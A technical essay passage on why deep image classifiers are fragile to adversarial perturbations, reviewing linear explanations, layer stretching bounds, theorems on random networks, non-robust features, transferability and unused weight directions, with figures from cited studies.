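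Network size is a poor explanation for why ordinary training fails to produce robust networks on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was fairly robust on its training pictures, so a network of practical size can represent a function that is fairly robust on those pictures. If the low estimates of intrinsic dimension are right, the law requires only about a million parameters, and widely used CIFAR-10 networks have ten million or more.

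Too small a size is a more plausible explanation for that network's much lower robust accuracy on new pictures. A network that is robust at every new picture may have to be much larger than one that is robust only at the training pictures. But too little training data could have the same effect, and we cannot use these theorems to tell the two causes apart for photographs.

Fitting the training data takes far fewer parameters than fitting it robustly, and this difference could affect what ordinary training learns even in a network large enough to do both. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained only to reduce its average loss will favour simple features that are easy to fit and ignore more complex robust ones. The accompanying theorem shows only that, if perturbations make a dataset harder to fit, the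 trained network may have low robust accuracy on new data.

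## How a small input change grows on its way through the layers

Networks of practical size can probably represent fairly robust classifiers, so the argument from depth now rests mainly on premise 4, that training finds one. Training starts from random weights and changes them only to reduce the loss. It therefore matters how a small input change behaves in a network that has not yet been made robust, and whether more layers make it grow.

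### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a single weighted sum, *w*·*x*, of *d* inputs. A perturbation *η* changes it by *w*·*η*. As in their one-step attack, an attacker with a max-norm budget *ε* gains most by moving every input by the full *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the sum by

$$w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d,$$

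where *m* is the average size of a weight. No input moves by more than *ε*, but the shift grows with the number of inputs.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, a crafted change of 8/255 to each input shifts the sum by about 96*m*. If all the weights have size *m* and each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift is typically *εm*√*d*, or about 1.7*m*. The crafted change shifts the sum √*d* ≈ 55 times as far, although both alter every colour value by the same amount.

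This difference helps explain why networks can withstand random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them. It also makes random noise a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two maxout networks on digits with random noise added, and the one-step attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

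A deep ReLU network is not a single weighted sum, but it behaves like one within each of its linear regions. For a particular picture, the units' on-off states in layer *ℓ* form a diagonal matrix $D_\ell$ of ones and zeros, and a network with *L* hidden layers computes the score

$$f(x) = u^{\top} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1\, x + c = v\cdot x + c.$$

Here *u* holds the output weights, and *c* combines the contributions of the biases. Multiplying the matrices gives the vector *v*, which has one effective weight per colour value. If a perturbation *η* switches no unit on or off, it changes the score by exactly *v*·*η*, so an attacker can shift the score by *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of these weights.

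Adding layers changes *v*, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it towards zero around the photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They pointed out that designers choose ReLU and maxout units, and tune sigmoid networks to stay in their nearly linear range, because nearly linear networks are easy to train.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported this with two further observations. When they moved a picture steadily along the direction of the one-step attack, the errors filled continuous stretches rather than isolated pockets. They also tested a deep maxout network and a softmax classifier without hidden layers on adversarial digits made for the maxout network. When both misclassified a digit, the two models chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers suggested that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier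 trained on the same data.

Szegedy and colleagues perturbed images of digits so that a softmax classifier misclassified every one. The same perturbations fooled their two networks with two hidden layers on only 2% and 3.9% of the digits. But these were the smallest perturbations that fooled the softmax classifier, so even a slight difference between the decision boundaries could explain why they rarely fooled the deeper networks.

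### Objections to the linear explanation

A shift in the score matters only if it is large compared with the score itself. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score *w*·*x* also grows in proportion to *d* when the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

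Tanay and Griffin tested whether having more inputs makes a linear classifier easier to fool. They trained one classifier to tell threes from sevens on 28 × 28 digits and another on digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both made errors on 2.7% of digits. Making them misclassify 99% took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel in each case. The classifier with 51 times as many inputs was therefore no easier to fool.

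Whether the ratio stays constant depends on how the weights relate to the picture. A trained linear classifier's weights follow the difference between the classes, so their contributions to *w*·*x* tend to have the same sign. Enlarging the picture repeats each contribution, so the score and the attacker's shift grow together. If the weights have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, and the score grows only like √*d* while the shift still grows like *d*. The objection therefore holds for trained linear classifiers on enlarged pictures but not for random weights.

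Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions that has no adversarial examples. The pictures are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. Training gives weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. Changing every pixel by 8/255 can move the weighted sum of the pixels by about 157, but the sum for a black or white picture is 2,500 away from the decision boundary. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would then also be unsure how to classify the picture.

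A further objection is that the perturbations look different for linear classifiers and deep networks. Those that fool a linear classifier on threes and sevens are plainly visible and resemble the average three minus the average seven, whereas those that fool a deep network on ImageNet are too faint to see and look like fine noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that high dimension and linearity are not enough to explain adversarial examples, and proposed that a boundary can lie close to the data because it tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary.

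Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Their algorithm goes through the network layer by layer, splitting a straight line through the input space into one piece for each linear region it crosses. They applied it to the line from a picture to the adversarial version made by the one-step attack, and to a line of the same length in a random direction.

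The line between a picture and its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, whereas the strictest form of the linear explanation would put both on the same piece. On MNIST, the adversarial direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random direction. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur judged that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

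They do rule out the strict version, which requires a constant gradient, but an attack can succeed without one. The total change in a score is each piece's slope along the line times its length, summed over all the pieces. This sum can be large if the slopes mostly have the same sign, however many pieces there are.

The approximation also improves as the budget shrinks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained a CIFAR-10 network in several ways and attacked each version with an iterative method, using a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one of the 256 levels. Regardless of the training method, the average size of the loss gradient almost perfectly predicted the share of pictures whose classification an attack could change.

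So the part of the linear explanation that survives is that many aligned changes add up while random ones cancel, and that a gradient is a good guide over short distances. Let *g*(*x*) be the gap between the highest score and a rival score. For small changes, the budget needed to close it is about

$$\varepsilon^{*} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\sum_i |\partial g/\partial x_i|}.$$

A network is fragile at inputs where the gap between its top two class scores is small relative to the gradient of that gap with respect to the input. Neither having many inputs nor behaving linearly is enough by itself to make this ratio small.

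### How much each layer can stretch a change

Depth can affect the gradients because each layer may enlarge the change that it receives from the one before. Szegedy and colleagues derived a limit on this growth. If the input to a ReLU layer changes by *r*, its weighted sums change by *Wr*, and the ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The layer's output therefore changes by at most

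$$\|Wr\|_2 \le \|W\|\,\|r\|_2,$$

where ‖*W*‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. That output is the next layer's input, so the factors multiply. After *K* layers, a perturbation of length ‖*r*‖ has become a change of at most

$$\|W_K\|\,\|W_{K-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\|\,\|r\|_2.$$

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these factors for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it acts on each spatial frequency separately. Its operator norm is therefore the largest stretch at any frequency, which makes it easier to calculate. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected layers.

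The product of the eight numbers, which Szegedy and colleagues did not calculate, is about 793,000. This figure leaves out the layers that normalise contrast. The pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, do not add to it because they cannot enlarge a change. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the highest score is ahead of the next by 10, the bound guarantees that the label stays the same only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. Changing one colour value by a single level produces a perturbation more than 400 times that length.

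AlexNet was easy to fool. On 64 pictures, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples with an average distortion of about 0.0065, or less than two levels per colour value. But the product of the layers' largest stretch factors doesn't establish this, because a change grows by that much only if each layer turns the direction it stretches most into the direction the next layer stretches most.

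Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz bound of 10, so the product of the bounds is 100, but the two layers together return any positive input unchanged. Even the true Lipschitz constant can be a poor guide to robustness.

The geometric mean of the eight bounds is about 5.5. Another layer with a bound of 5 would multiply the product by five, whether or not it made the network easier to fool. In most trained networks the product grows exponentially with depth, so it is weak evidence that depth does harm. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising each layer's bound during training to keep the product small.

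### Typical stretching under random weights

With random weights, we can calculate how much a layer typically stretches a change instead of how much it could. Take wide layers of equal size *n*, with independent weights of mean zero and variance *σ*²/*n*. A small change of length ‖*r*‖ alters each weighted sum by a random amount with variance *σ*²‖*r*‖²/*n*, and the activation function *φ* multiplies that amount by its slope. Over the whole layer, the squared length of the change grows by a factor of about

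$$\chi = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi'(z)^2\right],$$

where *z* is a typical weighted sum. If *χ* is above 1, nearby inputs move apart exponentially with depth until they are no longer close. At *χ* = 1.5, twenty layers lengthen a small change about 58 times. Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that random networks with S-shaped units behave this way when the weights are large enough. With smaller weights *χ* is below 1, and nearby inputs move together.

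ReLU networks don't have this kind of chaos. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for half of the sums and 0 for the rest, so *χ* is *σ*²/2. He initialisation sets *σ*² to 2, which makes *χ* exactly 1, so a small change keeps its size on average. Larger weights would make the change grow, but without biases the whole signal would grow in proportion.

Wide random ReLU layers make different inputs more alike. If two inputs are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. With enough such layers, the network gives practically every input the same label, so it has almost no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

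Batch normalisation is an exception. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* cites a proof that stacking many batch-normalised layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at initialisation, whatever the activation function.

### Gradients that depend on the picture's size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved more generally that when a ReLU network uses He initialisation, the size of its gradient at the start of training depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the architecture.

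The proof adds up all the routes through the network. A route from a colour value to a score passes through a chain of units and contributes the product of the weights along it, provided every ReLU on the way is on. The gradient with respect to that colour value is the sum of these contributions. Each ReLU is on half the time, which cancels the factor of 2 in He initialisation. The squared contribution of a route therefore averages, up to a constant, the product of

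$$\frac{1}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

over the units along it. The cross terms between routes average to zero because the weights do.

This product is also the probability of taking that particular route on a random walk backwards from the score, where each step chooses one of the current unit's inputs with equal chances. Every walk ends at some colour value, so the probabilities of all the routes add up to 1, whatever the number of layers and the number of units in each. The squared Euclidean length of the gradient therefore has the same average in a shallow network and a deep one.

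If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over *d* inputs, each entry has a typical size of 1/√*d*, and their absolute values add up to about √*d*. A max-norm attack of size *ε* can therefore shift a score by about *ε*√*d*. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the shift grows in proportion to *d*, which is too fast because they held the average weight *m* fixed, while standard initialisation makes weights smaller when a unit has more inputs.

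A small input change can substantially affect even a single random unit that receives a CIFAR-10 picture. If the unit's weights are normally distributed with variance 1/*d*, its score on a mid-grey picture typically has a magnitude of 0.5. An aligned change of 8/255 shifts the score by about 1.4, enough to change the sign of most scores, while a random change of the same size shifts it by about 0.03. For an ImageNet picture with 200,000 values, the aligned shift would be about 11.

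The theorem assumes that whether a ReLU is on does not depend on the weights, which is a good approximation at the start of training but not afterwards. It covers fully connected and convolutional layers but not residual connections, the shortcuts that let a signal skip layers in a ResNet. Replacing some convolutional steps with average pooling reduces the gradients, because pooling weights don't follow He initialisation.

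### Whether the dependence survives training

To test whether the growth with *d* persisted after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At each size, they trained a network with nearly the same structure and the same number of parameters. The sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew like √*d*, and so did vulnerability to attack, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on *d* and eventually removed it.

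*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* replied that batch normalisation confounded this experiment. The study instead enlarged MNIST digits and trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalisation on one of those layers. It then attacked the networks with 100 small steps and a max-norm budget of 0.1. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Pixels per side | Neither | Batch normalisation only | Weight decay only | Both |
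|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack in every comparison. With weight decay and no batch normalisation, accuracy was the same at 56 and 84 pixels. A linear classifier with weight decay also kept nearly all its robustness up to 112 pixels. The study concludes that vulnerability does not inherently depend on the number of inputs.

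That conclusion holds for trained networks, but batch normalisation cannot fully explain the original finding. Without batch normalisation or weight decay, accuracy under attack still fell from 66.7% to 47.6% as the digits got larger. The number of hidden units also grew, which may have contributed to the fall. It seems that ordinary training can leave the initial dependence on *d* in place, and that a penalty on large weights can remove it. Shafahi and colleagues' result that enlarging a picture doesn't make the task itself harder also supports this.

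The rule that depth makes no difference also fails after training. The same study trained VGG networks, a plain convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. Accuracy under attack fell from 55.6% with 8 layers to 53.7% with 11 and 40.3% with 13, although clean accuracy rose slightly. In fully connected networks on MNIST, also without batch normalisation, robustness increased with depth. These opposite trends must come from training or from the data, because He initialisation gives shallow and deep networks gradients of the same average size.

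### Theorems on random networks

Consider a classifier with two labels, where the sign of a single score decides the answer. A large gradient doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because the score may be large too, or the gradient may change before the score reaches zero. A series of theorems supplies the missing proof for classifiers of this kind that are networks with random weights.

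A random linear classifier shows what distance to expect. If its *d* weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score *w*·*x* has a typical size of ‖*x*‖, and the weight vector has a length of about √*d*. The distance from *x* to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so it is typically about

$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is 1.8% of the picture's Euclidean norm. For a mid-grey picture, that comes to 0.5, which is also the usual limit on the norm of an adversarial perturbation.

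Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, describe how researchers extended this estimate to deeper networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that random fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth, with each layer narrower than the one before, have adversarial examples at this distance, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that continuously following the gradient finds such examples. Bartlett and colleagues (2021) replaced the condition on width with a very mild one, and Montanari and Wu later removed that condition. In 2025, Daniely proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance than necessary and without a method for finding them.

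Daniely and Mehalel lowered the bound on the distance for convolutional networks to the same order, ‖*x*‖/√*d*, for images in which most values are not close to zero. A single gradient step of that order flips the label with probability at least 95% over the random weights. No method could succeed with a much shorter step in general, because a random linear classifier already requires a step of about this length.

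Their proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability when the picture is large:

1. The score at *x* is at most some constant *a*, positive or negative.
2. The gradient at *x* has a length of at least some constant *C*.
3. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from *x*, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

Everywhere in that ball, the gradient therefore has a length of at least 2*C*/3. Suppose the score is positive, and an attacker moves the picture a total distance of 2*a*/*C*, always in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The score falls by at least

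$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than *a*, so it becomes negative and the label flips. For a negative score the attacker moves the other way. A longer argument shows that one straight step is enough.

The distance 2*a*/*C* does not grow with *d*, the number of values in the picture. If those values have a typical size of about 1, the picture's length as a vector is about √*d*, so the distance becomes a smaller fraction of that length as *d* increases.

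The third fact is the hardest to prove. Daniely and Mehalel first show that a random convolutional layer has an operator norm below a fixed constant, so no layer can stretch a perturbation by more than that constant. Their proof separates the layer into frequencies, which also simplifies the AlexNet calculation. The gradient is also spread over so many values that a short step can't change it much. The network is therefore nearly linear over such a step, which supports the part of the linear explanation that still holds.

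Limited stretching thus helps the attacker in this proof. An untrained network can have moderate gradients and still be fragile, because its scores are also moderate and its inputs are long vectors. The AlexNet example showed the reverse, that a very large bound did not prove fragility.

The theorem assumes that the depth stays constant as the pictures grow, and that the number of channels (the values a layer computes at each position) does not increase too much from one layer to the next. It also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for the ReLU.

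Constant depth can mean 3 layers or 300, so adding any fixed number of layers doesn't remove the adversarial examples if the picture is large enough. But the theorem's constants depend on the depth and have no stated values, so it doesn't establish whether a 20-layer random network is somewhat more robust than a 10-layer one on pictures of a given size. Results of this kind need some limit on depth, because a random ReLU network with enough wide layers gives nearly every input the same label.

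### From random weights to trained ones

None of these theorems covers trained weights. With random weights, the scores are small compared with how much an attacker can change them, but training on cross-entropy favors a wider gap between the right score and the others. If that gap grows faster than the gradients, the network becomes harder to fool.

A typical MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of about 9.4, so the random-network distance ‖*x*‖/√*d* is about 0.33. The average perturbations that caused errors in Szegedy and colleagues' two networks with two hidden layers were about 1.6 and 1.8, roughly five times as long. The comparison is rough because the theorems don't specify their constants and an attack may miss the nearest adversarial example. Still, the difference suggests that training moves the decision boundary away from the digits, though not nearly as far as the task allows.

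The benefit may be mostly limited to the pictures the network was trained on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients shrank on training pictures during training but grew on test pictures, and that this difference increased with picture size, scaling as √*d*. They suggest that, away from its training points, a network may tend to return to its initial gradients. Batch normalisation could explain part of the difference, as it did for part of the dependence on picture size.

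## What the training data leave undecided

Ordinary training constrains a CIFAR-10 network only at 50,000 labelled images. Networks that classify all of them the same way can still give different outputs for any other image, and adding layers doesn't add examples. When several patterns predict the label, a network can't learn from the examples which one people rely on. The examples also contain no information about changes that never occur in the data.

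### Fragile patterns that predict the label

A network can become vulnerable to adversarial examples by learning real patterns in its data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well, and that ordinary training picks them up.

Their definitions use two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that for some *ρ* > 0

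$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is a robust feature if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows, so that for some *γ* > 0

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust, like the faint features in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed task. The ordinary training loss depends only on unaltered inputs, so minimizing it does not favor robust features.

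Ordinary training can favour fragile classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means, where the most accurate classifier uses a weighted sum of the measurements. If the measurements are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, and together they reach 99.8%. But the weights are 4 and 40, so the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the smaller measurement. An average example is 0.2 from the decision boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the larger measurement alone. In this model, adversarial training acts as if every measurement had extra variance, which reduces the weight of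 the smaller measurement most.

Training favors patterns that lower the loss in both shallow and deep networks, and a deeper network may be able to compute more such patterns.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether photographs really contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
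2. For each training picture they chose a target class, either at random or always the next class on the list, so that every cat got the target "deer".
3. They altered the picture in 100 gradient steps, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, to make the network assign it to the target class.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

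With random targets, the new network labelled 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. With next-class targets, it labelled 43.7% correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, with a larger budget, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original data.

The next-class result is more telling because a network that had learned from the visible content would have labeled the test cats as deer, and its accuracy would have been close to zero, below the 10% expected from guessing. Only the small perturbations linked the training pictures to their new labels in a way that could help on the test set, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

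The random version is weaker evidence, because the perturbations may also have slightly strengthened robust features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage does not explain the next-class result well, because the original picture's robust features are much stronger and point to the wrong answer.

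In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the outputs of its last hidden layer for each training picture. They then changed the pixels of a different, randomly chosen picture until that layer gave nearly the same outputs, and gave the rebuilt picture the training picture's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy on the original test pictures of classifiers trained on each set of rebuilt pictures.

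| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Euclidean budget 0.25 | Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, with no extra layers and no adversarial examples in the new network's training. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. But the robustness came from the adversarially trained network used to modify the images, and much of it did not transfer. At the larger budget, that network kept 70.9% accuracy and the new one only 21.9%.

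Discarding fragile features leaves less information in each picture, so robust training should need more examples. Ilyas and colleagues connect this with a task that Schmidt and colleagues constructed, in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one requires on the order of √*d* examples, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, √*d* is about 55. Having too few training examples could contribute to the large drop in robust accuracy between training pictures and new ones.

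### Adversarial examples that fool several networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools another. Shared features would explain this. If a fragile pattern is in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn it, and an attack that reverses the pattern will affect all of them.

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456 units. For each network, they altered the test digits just enough to make it misclassify all of them, with an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, and then tested the other two networks on the altered digits. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged to 0.1. The table gives the error rates,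 with the results for the enlarged changes in brackets.

| Digits altered to fool | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% (100%) | 26.2% (98%) | 5.9% (43%) |
| B | 6.3% (96%) | 100% (100%) | 5.1% (22%) |
| C | 8.2% (27%) | 8.2% (50%) | 100% (100%) |
| None (random noise of the same size) | 2.2% (2.6%) | 2.6% (2.8%) | 2.4% (2.7%) |

The smallest successful changes transferred poorly, but slightly larger ones transferred far better than noise, including between networks of different depths. The perturbations that only just fooled the first softmax classifier rarely fooled networks with two hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues also tested digits altered to fool a softmax classifier with stronger weight decay, which required changes of 0.1. The two deeper networks misclassified 35.9% and 27.3% of these digits, while random noise of the same size caused no errors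 in either.

These results only partly fit the idea of shared features. The enlarged changes transferred almost perfectly between A and B, which differ in size but learned from the same digits. The rates fell to 43% and 27% between A and C, which are the same size but learned from different digits. So the data matter more than network size, but some of what A and B share seems specific to their 30,000 training digits rather than common to handwritten digits in general.

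Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They used a ResNet-50 to make the pictures with next-class labels, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The shared-features explanation predicts this result, but five designs is a small sample, and a general similarity between some designs and the ResNet-50 could produce the same ranking.

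### Fragility without useful features

Some adversarial examples don't exploit useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues describe a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, and claim only that networks will remain vulnerable as long as training lets them use non-robust features.

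Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, citing a 2023 conference paper that found networks trained on "robust features" were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. Ilyas and colleagues had checked their own network with up to 2,500 gradient steps and a second type of attack, and its accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Even if Ilyas and colleagues' figures are too high, the next-class experiment is still valid because it measures accuracy on unaltered pictures, which doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

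*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that networks are fragile because their features share units. Features have to share units when a network represents more features than it has units, which is called *superposition*.

An attacker could exploit the fact that features share units. Suppose a layer of 100 units stores 1,000 features, each as a random direction of length 1. Any two directions overlap slightly, by about 0.08 on average, ignoring the sign. If an attacker can shift each of the other 999 features by just 0.01, up or down as needed, the reading of the remaining feature moves by about 999 × 0.01 × 0.08 ≈ 0.8. None of the other 999 features has changed noticeably, and every feature could be robust if the network stored it separately. If this explanation is right, adding units to each layer should help by reducing the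 overlap, but adding a layer of the same width may not. The calculation assumes that small pixel changes can move all the features independently, which may not be true of a trained network.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Weights that never learn a useful pattern can still make a network fragile. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, with a value of zero. The gradient for a weight attached to a pixel is proportional to the pixel's value, so the weights attached to corner pixels keep their random starting values throughout ordinary training. These weights do no harm on normal digits, but an attacker can brighten the corners to send an arbitrary signal into the network.

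Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this idea into a theorem. They consider inputs with *d* values that all lie in a flat subspace, leaving *ℓ* perpendicular directions in which the data don't vary. The network has one hidden layer of *m* ReLU units and no biases:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

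Training changes the weight vectors $w_i$ but leaves the output weights $u_i$ at their starting values of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to each $w_i$. Those inputs lie in the subspace, so the component of $w_i$ orthogonal to it never changes.

This reason applies to fully connected networks of any depth. Each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and later layers change only the multiples. The reason does not apply directly to convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights on small patches across the image.

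Melamed and colleagues first show that the leftover weights make the output steep in the empty directions. If *k* units are active at an input in the subspace, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

When half the units are active and the training data leave nearly all directions empty, the slope is about 0.5. The score at the training points closest to the boundary grows only slowly with *d*, while a picture's length grows like √*d*. A slope of this size therefore suggests that a step much shorter than the picture's length can change the label.

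They then construct such a step. For a positive score, the attacker adds the leftover weights of all units that lower the score and subtracts those of all units that raise it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the step increases the input to each unit that lowers the score and decreases the input to each unit that raises it. The score falls until the label flips. For a negative score, the attacker moves the opposite way. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only its sign and length change.

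Such a perturbation moves the picture away from all possible data of both classes. Unlike the perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' account, it therefore doesn't need a pattern that predicts the label.

The theorem's bounds are too loose for real pictures. It requires *ℓ* ≥ 32(*m* − 1) log(*m*²*d*), which allows at most eight hidden units for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. With a quarter of the units active and opposed to the current label, the guaranteed length is about 45 times the score, while the cube of possible pictures has a diagonal of 55. Melamed and colleagues call the width limit a technical limitation of their proof. The result is best read as describing how the distance grows with *d*.

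Real pictures also vary a little in nearly every direction. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. The images vary very little in the remaining directions, so training should change the weights there slowly, but it does change them. Whether similar theorems hold for data on curved surfaces is an open problem.

### Shrinking the leftover weights

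If leftover starting weights cause the problem, smaller ones should help, and Melamed and colleagues prove that they reduce the gradient outside the subspace. Reducing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1/√*d* to 1/(*d*√2) limits that part of the gradient to 1/√*d*. For CIFAR-10, this makes the starting weights about 78 times smaller than usual. The distance to the boundary in those directions can then be of the same order as the length of the picture vector.

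Weight decay has the same effect. It multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − *ηλ* at every step, where *η* is the step size and *λ* the strength of the penalty, and nothing in the data pushes them back up. With *η* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.0005, shrinking them by a factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. This may partly explain why weight decay made networks so much more robust on enlarged MNIST digits, which have many pixels that are always black.

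Melamed and colleagues tested a three-layer network on digits restricted to 32 directions and on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance that an unrestricted attack had to cover, but made almost no difference to attacks that stayed inside the data's subspace.

Weights that the training data leave undecided are unlikely to be the main problem in image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images rebuilt from an ordinary network, using a weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks such weights. The trained network was still only 0.8% accurate under the weaker attack.

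### Classifiers that use only part of the difference

A network can also be fragile in directions where the data do vary, if it doesn't use most of what separates the classes. Gao and colleagues call this failure feature compression. Their simplest example has *d* random points in *d* dimensions, each with its own label. The points are about √(2*d*) apart, so a classifier that assigns the label of the nearest point withstands perturbations of up to half that distance, about 39 for *d* = 3,072. A linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right label and 0 for all the others can be made to misclassify a point by a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with *d*.

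The score for one label must be zero at the other *d* − 1 points, and only one direction is perpendicular to all of them. The score can therefore depend only on a point's component along that direction, which typically has a size of about 1, although the whole point has a length of about 55. An attacker only needs to change that small component. Adding more layers without non-linear units between them can't help.

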